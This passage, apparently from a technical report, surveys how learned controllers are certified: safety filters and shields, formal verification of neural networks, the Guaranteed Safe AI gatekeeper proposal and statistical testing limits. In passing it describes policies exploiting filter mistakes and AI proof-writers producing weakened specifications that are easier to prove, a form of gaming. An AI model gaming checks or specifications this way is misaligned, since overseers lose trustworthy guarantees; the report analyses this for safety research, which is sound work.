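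A predictive safety filter avoids calculating the whole region by planning at each step while the system runs. It searches for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. Every predicted state in the plan must be safe, and the last must lie in a small region where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. If the filter finds a plan, the system takes the first action and the filter plans again. If not, the system follows the rest of the last plan the filter found. In the version described in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024), the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of steps planned, so planning twice as far ahead takes eight times as much.

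### Handing over to a simpler controller

In run-time assurance, a simple, verified controller takes over from a learned one when letting the learned one continue would be unsafe. Engineers need to check only the simple controller and the rule for switching. Goodall and Belardinelli's backup controller is a linear formula that steers the system towards a balance point and keeps it within a set region while the backup is running.

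Before each learned action, the filter predicts the states the system would pass through if it took that action and then let the backup control it for a fixed number of steps. The action goes ahead if these states, with a margin for uncertainty, are safe and the last one is inside the backup's region. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately. The guarantee allows a small chance of error at each step and adds these chances to bound the total risk. In a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot, allowing a one in 10,000 chance of error per step over 1,000 steps guaranteed at least a 90% probability of safety.

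On all ten tasks, the measured safety probability at the end of training was 1.00, above the guaranteed values of 0.90 to 0.99. The hopping robot, whose state takes 11 numbers to describe, stayed upright, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method's usefulness depends on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the region that engineers can verify for it.

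### Experiments with and without filters

Krasowski and colleagues compared training with and without a safety filter on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They used five versions of standard training algorithms and repeated each training run ten times.

On the quadrotor task, three of the five algorithms produced policies with violation rates of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96 without a filter. Every filtered policy had a rate of 0.00. On the easier pendulum task, the trained policies had no violations even without a filter, although the unfiltered ones had broken the limits during training.

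The filters did not generally reduce performance. On the quadrotor, one algorithm averaged a reward of −0.86 without a filter and between −0.27 and −0.44 with a filter. Replacement performed best on average and intervened less often than the other two types of filter. With one algorithm, projection changed about half of all actions, while replacement with random safe actions changed 5%. Subtracting some reward whenever the filter intervened usually trained the policy to trigger it less often.

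The simulation results are weaker evidence for a certificate than they look, because the simulated disturbances came from the same bounded range that the researchers used to compute the safe region. The experiment confirms that the filters work when their assumptions hold, which the theorem already implied, but it does not test gusts stronger than the model allows for.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports similar results for a drone. In one test, a second drone could fly anywhere, and the shield was designed as if that drone were trying to cause a collision. The shielded drone never crashed, and it learned its route in a fraction of the time an unshielded drone took because it did not have to learn to avoid the other one. In another test, each cell had a 5% chance of wind blowing the drone off course. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over 20 steps led to faster learning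 and higher reward than a zero-risk shield or no shield. The zero-risk shield sent the drone on a long detour around a building.

Besides safety and faster learning, the article lists as benefits that a shield leaves safe actions alone and that engineers can build expert knowledge into it. The drawbacks it lists include the need for a correct model and the effort of computing a shield for a realistic model. Current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. A strict shield can also slow learning by keeping the agent away from situations it would have learned from.

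### Shields that tolerate some risk

An absolute shield blocks any action that could lead to disaster, which may be almost every action. Probabilistic shields instead allow an action if the agent could still keep its risk within a threshold afterwards. But the risks can add up over many steps. Suppose the threshold is 5% and a drone keeps taking a shortcut with a 5% chance of a crash. The shield allows the shortcut each time because the drone could avoid any further risk afterwards. After 20 shortcuts, the chance of a crash is about 64%. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a policy can break its specification in this way even when the shield works as designed.

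Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can, in general, allow every policy that meets a probabilistic safety specification and block every policy that doesn't. For example, suppose a robot enters the left or right aisle with equal probability. Each aisle has a shortcut that always ends in a collision, and the specification allows a 50% risk of collision. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one aisle meets the specification, but a policy that takes it in both always collides. When the robot is in the left aisle, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one. It therefore has to either block some policies that meet the specification or allow some that don't.

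Heck and colleagues also built shields that keep the total risk below the limit. These shields allow more actions than earlier safe designs, but may need large records of past behaviour. Blocking a few harmless actions need not prevent certification, because it makes a robot slower without making it less safe. However, an assessor cannot treat a probabilistic shield's threshold as the system's failure rate without checking which kind of shield it is.

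The probabilities in the model also have to be right. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) points out that most shields assume known probabilities, which engineers seldom have. If the wind blew the drone off course in 50 of 1,000 trials, a shield that treats 5% as exact may allow too much risk. The paper's method calculates a range for each probability, here roughly 3.7% to 6.5% at 95% confidence, and assumes the worst value in that range. In the experiments, shields based on single estimates could break the safety limit, while the robust shields kept to it and became less restrictive as more data came in. The method gives a guarantee with a stated confidence, as a certificate requires, but the guarantee applies only where the wind behaves as it did in the trials.

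### Whether the learned policy still needs to be trusted

Within its model, a shield with an absolute guarantee works for any policy, even one designed to cause a crash. This is a much stronger result than a limit on average cost. The safety argument no longer depends on the policy, its least understood component, but depends entirely on the remaining components.

Even a valid proof that a safety filter prevents collisions doesn't guarantee safety if it wrongly assumes that the sensor readings are accurate. Suppose a robot moving at 2 m/s needs 1.4 metres to stop, and its filter orders full braking when the gap to a person falls to 1.5 metres. An engineer can prove that the robot will stop 0.1 metres short of the person. But if the sensor reports 1.5 metres when the true gap is 1.0, the robot travels 0.4 metres before its brakes act, brakes over the remaining 0.6 metres and hits the person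 at about 1.3 m/s.

If engineers know that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.5 metres, they can make the robot brake when the sensor reports 1.9 metres instead. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a filter that similarly allows for measurement noise, to withstand deliberate attacks on a system's perception. But no margin helps if the sensor misses a person completely. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly, and Krasowski and colleagues conclude that engineers must verify the perception system too.

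Perception systems are often neural networks themselves, so a filter that relies on one still requires trust in a neural network. If the robot has to brake for someone ten times an hour and the certificate allows one unsafe event per 100,000 hours, someone still has to show that the perception system makes no more than one dangerous mistake in a million encounters.

A filter can fail to prevent a collision if its model of the robot is wrong. For example, if a damp floor cuts the robot's braking to 1.5 m/s², the robot needs about 1.7 metres to stop, and a filter that brakes 1.5 metres from the person lets the robot hit them at about 0.8 m/s. A wrong model can also make the filter itself cause harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that differences between simulation and reality can make a projection filter correct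 actions in an inconsistent direction.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides tools that turn a simulated grid world into a model with a single command, so the user does not need to write or even inspect the model. This is reasonable when the simulator's rules fully describe the environment, but nobody has a complete set of rules for a warehouse.

Filters that learn their model from data can reduce violations, but their guarantee is weaker. Goodall and Belardinelli's system had some violations early in training, before its model was accurate. Gronauer and colleagues used five neural networks to predict the system's motion and allowed a plan only if it was safe under all five predictions. This led to far fewer violations than ordinary constrained training, but not always zero. Adding a rough physical model with parameters that were off by 20% cut violations roughly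 another tenfold, to zero on the pendulum task and nearly zero with a simulated drone.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that becomes more cautious when its recent predictions have been wrong. The filter improved safety in simulation and on hardware, but the paper says it offers no formal guarantee because it reacts to errors only after they appear. The paper also says that rescue manoeuvres may take the system into situations missing from the data used to calibrate the filter.

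Once a filter can make mistakes, how often the policy relies on it matters again. Reinforcement learning may also train the policy to exploit those mistakes, since a policy rewarded for speed will tend to find any dangerous shortcut the filter wrongly allows.

A safety filter cannot prevent harm once every available action is unsafe. For example, if a robot is moving at 2 m/s and someone steps out from behind a shelf 0.8 metres ahead, every possible command leads to a collision. The filter can prevent this only by acting earlier, such as by limiting the robot to 1.4 m/s wherever a shelf restricts its view to 0.8 metres. If the person might also be running, zero may be the only speed that is certainly safe.

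Engineers often respond by weakening the specification. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a common version excludes unavoidable violations caused by others, so a robot that did everything it could to prevent a violation does not count as unsafe. This may be a fair way to assign blame, but a certificate based on it guarantees less than the public might assume, because people can still get hurt.

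A disturbance or fault can also push a system outside its safe region. The filter in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) works only inside the region, and outside it the training run ends or restarts. A warehouse robot cannot restart the way a simulator can, so it needs a fallback such as braking. Braking is often good enough on a warehouse floor, but it would not help an aircraft.

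Predictive filters have a similar gap when they cannot find a plan. In tests by Gronauer and colleagues, this happened in up to 2% of steps on most tasks, and in about 39% in the worst case with a simulated arm. If the search failed for as many consecutive steps as the plan was long, their program turned the safety limits into penalties. The filter was then no longer enforcing the limits, so an assessor should count those steps as unfiltered.

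To build a shield, engineers must first mark the unsafe states, and nobody knows how to do that for open-ended conversation. To work backwards from those states, they would also need a model of everything a user might type or do next. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe methods do not apply where no safety model is available.

Developers can train a second model to score each answer and block the harmful ones. This may prevent a lot of harm, but this model, like the cost model in Safe RLHF, only estimates how harmful an answer is. Exact filters remain useful for some of a language-model agent's actions on a computer. A program can reliably stop the agent from deleting files outside one folder or paying out more than a set amount, as long as every such command passes through the filter. It has no comparable way to check whether an email that the agent is allowed to send will mislead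 its reader.

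## Formal proofs about trained networks and their surroundings

Formal verification proves that a trained network's outputs obey a stated rule for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tested. It applies to the network itself, whereas safety filters work around a learned policy. Researchers can now produce such proofs for many small networks, and some want developers to supply proofs, or guarantees nearly as strong, for the most capable AI systems too.

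### What a proof about a network states

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that uses 45 neural networks of about 300 neurons each. Each network receives five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores each of five possible instructions, such as a hard left turn or no turn. The system issues the instruction with the lowest score.

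A rule for such a network combines a condition P on the inputs with a condition Q on the outputs. For example, an engineer might require that whenever another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching (P), "no turn" never has the lowest score (Q). If N(x) is the network's output for input x, the claim to prove is

P(x) → Q(N(x)) for every x.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, explain that many verifiers, the programs that attempt such proofs, search for an input that meets P but violates Q. Any such input is a counterexample that disproves the rule. If the verifier can show that none exists, the rule holds throughout the range.

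Researchers wrote ten rules for ACAS Xu. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 checks of whether a network obeys a rule. Early verifiers took between seconds and days per check and never finished some. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers have now settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The rule held in 139 cases. In the other 47, about a quarter, the verifiers found an input for which the network breaks the rule.

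Even where the rule holds, the proof covers only one instruction at one moment. Whether two aircraft avoid colliding also depends on the sensors, how well each aircraft carries out its turn, and what the other aircraft does.

### Why exact verification is hard

Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs max(0, z), a function called ReLU. The neuron is "off" when z is negative and "on" when it is positive. For any one pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming can settle the question quickly. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

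Mandal and colleagues note that verifying networks of this type is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm solves all such problems quickly.

One set of test problems in the competition shows why verifying networks is hard. Each problem starts as a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The corresponding network has inputs a, b and c between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The expression a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero excludes values in between. Some input makes all these outputs zero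 exactly when the formula can be satisfied, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every formula of this kind.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and verifiers often do much better. Four of them solved all 100 of these logic problems, which had up to 100 variables. They avoid checking most patterns by calculating bounds. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, a neuron computes h = ReLU(x), the output is y = h − x, and the rule is y ≤ 1.5. If the verifier treats h and x as unrelated, it can prove only that y is at most 1 − (−1) = 2, which isn't enough to prove the rule, so it splits the problem in two. When x is positive, h equals x and y is 0. When x is negative, h is 0 and y is at most 1. The rule therefore holds in both halves. The best verifiers use tighter bounds, split only where the bounds fail, and run the calculations on graphics processors.

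### How large a network verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, settled 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table shows its results on six sets of questions.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Rule proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
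| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network had 138 million parameters, but parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The verifier settled every question about that network but left more than a third of those about the tiny transformers unresolved, partly because the people who set the transformer questions had removed the easy ones. The proofs about the image classifiers also cover a narrow range of inputs. Each question is whether slight changes to the pixels of one picture could change its label, so a proof does not apply to a different photograph of the same object.

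The traffic-sign results are more relevant to cars than the 138-million-parameter result. No verifier proved any rule for the traffic-sign networks, and α,β-CROWN found that small pixel changes could alter the network's answer in 36 of 45 cases.

For the sentence classifiers, a language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then uses those numbers to classify the sentence, for example by whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The proofs cover only the small network. They show that it gives the same answer throughout a box in the space of those 30 numbers, drawn around a sentence and computer-generated rewordings of it. They don't cover rewordings that the language model places outside the box.

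Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed verifier 94 times. Another entrant, which had ten errors elsewhere, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose false proofs because it contains few rules known to be false. Most verifiers also treat the network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but a deployed network rounds them.

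When a verifier reports that a rule holds, the competition does not require a proof that another program can check, although the organisers want one eventually. An authority relying on such an answer would be trusting a large and complicated program. Collins Aerospace still contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, because certification authorities will want evidence that such networks are correct and robust. Seven verifiers settled all 62 questions about these networks, and 17 of the rules turned out to be false.

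### Neural certificates

A rule about a single output does not show that a system stays safe over time. A verifier could join copies of the network, one for each time step, but a 50-step manoeuvre would then need 50 copies. Engineers can avoid this with a certificate function, V, which assigns a number to every state. In Mandal and colleagues' version, V must meet three conditions, where α > β and ε > 0.

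1. V is at most β in every starting state.
2. V is at least α in every unsafe state.
3. From any state where V is at most β and the system has not reached its goal, the controller's next step lowers V by at least ε.

If a system meets these conditions, V starts at or below β and can only decrease, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. Because V falls by at least ε at each step and cannot fall forever, the system must also reach its goal. The steady decrease is the idea behind Lyapunov functions, which engineers have long used to prove that a system settles down. The gap between α and β serves the same purpose as a barrier function. A neural certificate is a V that is itself a neural network, trained to meet the conditions. "Certificate" here means a mathematical object, not an authority's approval.

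Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme, that such certificates take far less computation to check than to find. A check covers one step from each state, however long the system runs, while the search may go through many candidates that fail. Mandal and colleagues, however, call these certificates difficult to learn and "even more difficult to verify". Both statements can be true because training a network to meet the conditions at sampled states is fairly easy, but proving that it meets them at every state is another NP-complete problem. Finding a valid certificate takes the most computation because it includes every failed check.

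Mandal and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft that has to dock with another without exceeding a speed limit. The limit is about 0.2 metres per second near the target and rises slightly with distance. Controllers trained with ordinary reinforcement learning docked in all 4,000 simulated runs, but the one with two layers of 16 neurons kept to the speed limit in 30% of them, and the one with two layers of 32 neurons in only 5%.

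The researchers then trained a controller with two layers of 20 neurons together with a slightly larger certificate network. After each round of training, a verifier searched for states that broke the conditions, and the next round used those states and others near them. The process ended when the verifier proved that no such states remained. Within a 12-hour limit, a single certificate could cover starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis. To cover more distant positions, the researchers trained a chain of controllers, each of which brings the spacecraft into the region where the next one's certificate applies. A chain of five covered starting positions up to 11 metres away and took a little over nine hours to produce.

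The proof shows that the spacecraft docks from anywhere in that square and never breaks the speed limit at any time step. It applies to a model in which the spacecraft moves in a plane, a linear approximation describes its orbit, the controller receives the spacecraft's exact position and speed, and the thrusters deliver exactly the commanded force. No number of simulations could have covered every starting point. But the controllers are very small by current standards, and a real spacecraft has sensor errors and thruster faults that the model leaves out.

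A quadrotor problem in the 2026 competition raises the same issue more sharply. Two verifiers settled all 80 questions about its certificate, but the model of the quadrotor's motion was itself a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations. The proofs apply to a real quadrotor only if someone also bounds how far the network's predictions can be from the aircraft's actual motion.

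### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of reasoning to the most capable AI systems. Their proposed approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both.

The world model is needed because people usually care about what happens after an output, such as whether anyone gets hurt, rather than about the output itself. The model need not describe everything, but it has to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and where there is uncertainty it should include too much rather than too little.

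One of the paper's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to refuse sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the verifier has to show for each order that the risk stays below a set limit. The software for refusing an order is simple, but the world model is hard to build because biologists cannot reliably predict from a sequence alone whether it is dangerous.

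Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible forms of each part by how much safety they would provide. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with informal testing at level 1 and automated searches for failures in the middle. Only the top three levels give strong guarantees. At level 8, the verifier reports how much of the range of possibilities it has covered. At level 9, it gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, and at level 10, it does so with a proof short enough for people to read.

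The guarantee can apply to the AI system itself or to each of its outputs. In the second case, often called a gatekeeper, the AI system proposes a plan or a program, which is carried out only if the verifier approves it. A gatekeeper resembles the run-time shields that engineers use on robots, but its model and specification are much more ambitious.

### Whether the world model can be right

The most obvious objection is that the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that people may be unable to write an adequate model by hand for a system that deals with human users, economies or ecosystems. They also warn that models learned from data can make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations.

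Their first reply is that the guarantee can take the model's uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but when there are many steps, ε must be very small for the guarantee to be strong. The warehouse robot makes 18,000 decisions an hour. If its model has a one in a million chance of being wrong at each step, the formula guarantees only about a 98% chance of a safe hour. To guarantee no more than one unsafe event per 100,000 hours, the chance of error would have to be about one in 1.8 billion per step, and the proof itself can't provide evidence for that figure.

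The model can also include a whole set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting what people will do, and the proof must then hold for all of them. The robot's model, for example, includes people walking in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. This works well when physical limits keep the set small. No such limits apply to what people do with a chatbot's answers, so hardly any answer could be proved safe.

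Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system must be able to predict the world to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if AI is capable enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This supports the claim that such a model can exist, but it doesn't show that people could read or check it, and the paper acknowledges that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when the subject is human behaviour. The argument also doesn't cover accidents, which an AI system can cause because it predicts badly.

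Their last reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the most persuasive of the four replies for certification, since an authority can challenge a written assumption. They also recommend monitoring the deployed system for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trusted backup ready to take over.

### Whether anyone can specify the harm

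Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm from a chatbot's advice is hard to put into a formula. A rule against advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would avoid the need for a formula, but it would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases. A simpler stand-in for harm, such as the learned cost in Safe RLHF, can fail once a capable system optimises against it.

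When the parts of a system are hard to specify, engineers can specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. They can state that a car must not hit pedestrians, even though nobody can write down what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian. They can also begin with rules that are easy to state, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that AI chips work only in permitted places. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions conflict.

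They add that most other approaches to AI safety need a specification too, which is only partly true. Human judges can call an answer harmful without having a formula for harm. Their judgements are inconsistent and limited to the answers they see, but the judges can assess the harm itself. A proof about permitted chip locations is much firmer, but it would support a certificate only for that requirement.

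### Whether frontier models are too large

Many language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times as many as the largest network in the 2026 competition. Even for these smaller networks, most proofs covered only narrow ranges of inputs. No verifier is close to proving a useful rule about everything a leading language model might write.

Dalrymple and colleagues' approach largely avoids this problem because a gatekeeper checks the output rather than the network. If a language model writes a program to control a pump, the verifier needs to examine only the program, which may be a few hundred lines long. They also suggest replacing neural networks with ordinary software that AI systems would write or extract from a trained network, because existing methods can verify such software much more easily. Both ideas suit tasks with a definite product, but they offer less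 for conversations or for agents that take thousands of small actions, each harmless on its own.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, set out research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of leading AI companies. They list designs with guaranteed safety as a research goal, but say that verifiable world models "remain challenging to construct". They expect that AI systems could turn only part of what they know into verified code, just as a physicist could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises the physicist's own mother. They add that guarantees may cover only some components of a system.

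Part of the difficulty is deciding exactly what to prove. Song and colleagues report that developers struggle to define what a leading model should refuse to do. People can use the same laboratory instructions for medicine or for a weapon, and a user can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Scientists also still largely do not understand what goals, if any, these models have, so most alignment work concerns only their behaviour. Nobody could prove that a model has good intentions without first working out what that means in terms of its weights.

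### How ARIA changed its programme

The largest test of these ideas is the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the proposal appeared. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that leading AI systems could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

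Ammann, the programme's director, explains in the May 2026 version that AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained its own AI models and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal proofs. The aim is now to make society more resilient through verified software and hardware and safer control of infrastructure such as power grids.

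The programme will start with cybersecurity, where there is a good precedent. In an earlier American military project, formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The drawback was the amount of work needed for the proofs, which grows quickly with the size of the system. Ammann expects AI to change this.

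The new plan moves away from the idea of a gatekeeper around every powerful AI system, but Ammann attributes this to speed and politics, not to a discovery that the mathematics fails. The plan also focuses effort where specifications are easiest to write. For example, "no outsider can read this memory" is a much more definite requirement than "this advice does no harm".

### What AI-written proofs change

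AI systems can now write long formal proofs. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a checker can consist of a few hundred lines of human-written code, so an assessor needs to understand only that code and not the proof.

AI is also speeding up work on the verifiers. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months. It settled 3,108 questions to the winner's 3,164 and, unlike the winner, had no recorded errors.

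Making proofs faster and easier to produce would remove one of the main practical obstacles to using them in certification. A developer who can generate a proof overnight can produce a new one each time the policy is retrained. AI-written proofs should help most with the conventional software around a neural network, such as filters, backup controllers and operating systems. Verifying the network itself remains NP-complete, though AI may get better at finding certificates that are easy to check.

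A checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so it will also accept a proof of the wrong requirement. Suppose an AI system translates the warehouse robot's safety rule as "the robot never passes within 1 metre of a detected person at more than 0.5 metres per second". The word "detected" makes the rule much easier to prove, because a robot whose broken sensor detects nobody satisfies it. A developer who rewards an AI system for finding proofs may get more translations like this. Ammann therefore expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people audit them by finding odd cases and hidden premises. An outside party also needs a reason to believe that the proof is about the system that was delivered.

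An audit of the text cannot check every assumption. Only measurements in the warehouse can show how often somebody moves faster than the speed assumed in the robot's proof.

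## Statistical testing and the number of trials it needs

Statistical testing means running the finished system many times under realistic conditions, counting the failures and calculating a confidence bound on the failure rate. The tester doesn't need to understand the policy or model its environment. The main drawback is the number of trials required, which rises as the tolerated failure rate falls.

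### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the warehouse robot has a probability p of making at least one close pass at speed during a shift, and that shifts are independent. The chance that it completes n shifts without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 2,995 clean shifts in a row is just under 5%, and it is smaller still for any higher p. A tester who sees such a run can therefore rule out every rate of 1 in 1,000 or more at 95% confidence.

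For a confidence level C, the number of clean trials required is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, n is about 3/p at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99% confidence n is about 4.6/p, and at 50% it is about 0.7/p.

The robot's certificate allows at most one unsafe event per 100,000 hours. Supporting the claim that the robot meets this limit would take 300,000 test hours without an unsafe event, or about 3.4 years with ten robots running day and night. The 2,000 clean hours in the earlier example rule out only rates above about one event per 670 hours, which is 150 times the permitted rate.

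For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the rule requires about 3 billion failure-free hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for 342,000 years, and a test fleet of 1,000 aircraft for 342 years.

A chatbot is much quicker to test, but people also use it far more. If testers run 10,000 conversations and find no harmful answer, they can rule out rates above 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, a rate just below that would still produce about 300 harmful answers a day. That might be tolerable if the worst answer is rude, but not if it helps somebody build a weapon.

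These are minimum figures because they assume that testers see no failures. With one failure, testers need about 4.7/p trials in total to support the same claim, and with two they need about 6.3/p.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

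Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined whether developers could shorten testing by extrapolating from the improvement they see as they fix bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

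Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

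Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But if they fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably include no joint failure, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. The same difficulty applies to the warehouse robot's policy and its safety filter. Multiplying their failure rates gives a very low combined rate, but confirming that they fail independently would take about as much testing as confirming that rate directly.

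Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in. They showed that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure should expect it to run for a further t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

An observer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will last another 1,000. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give even odds on a billion more.

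An assessor who already trusts the system can claim more, but then testing contributes little. In the simplest version of the model, to give even odds of a million hours without failure after a test of only 1,000 hours, the assessor must already have given even odds of 999,000 hours before the test. A good record with earlier products doesn't justify that much trust. If a development method has succeeded on all of its first ten projects, similar reasoning still gives it a one in 12 chance of falling short on the next.

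Neither paper sets a fixed limit on what testing can show. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their one-in-a-billion target takes about 1.3 years of testing. An emergency shutdown system may be close to this case, but a robot that makes five decisions a second is not. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that faster computers have made much longer simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the testing software works properly and detects every failure.

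### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour.

Their other calculations allow for failures during the test. The table gives the miles needed at 95% confidence for three kinds of event, with the human rate per 100 million miles in brackets.

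| Claim | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileages in the last row give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars are only 5% safer than human drivers, the figure for deaths rises from 11 billion to 215 billion miles, because a smaller difference is harder to separate from chance. Crashes and injuries are common enough to measure much sooner. But a developer who relies on them must assume that a car with fewer crashes also has fewer deaths, which may be wrong if the car makes different mistakes from a human driver.

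The miles driven by a large fleet on public roads can support a decision to keep using the cars, but not the original decision to release them. Kalra and Paddock's example uses 100 cars, and a common objection is that this is an absurdly small fleet. In a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass use before it starts. A fleet of 100,000 cars is already in mass use, but developers can reduce this problem by expanding in stages, as robotaxi companies have done. The public still bears the risk of the early miles.

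### Adding test results to earlier evidence

Strigini instead criticizes the calculation for treating the car as a complete unknown, when nobody would build one without taking many precautions that give some confidence before the first mile. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Strigini, Zhao and colleagues therefore asked how much safe driving can add to that confidence.

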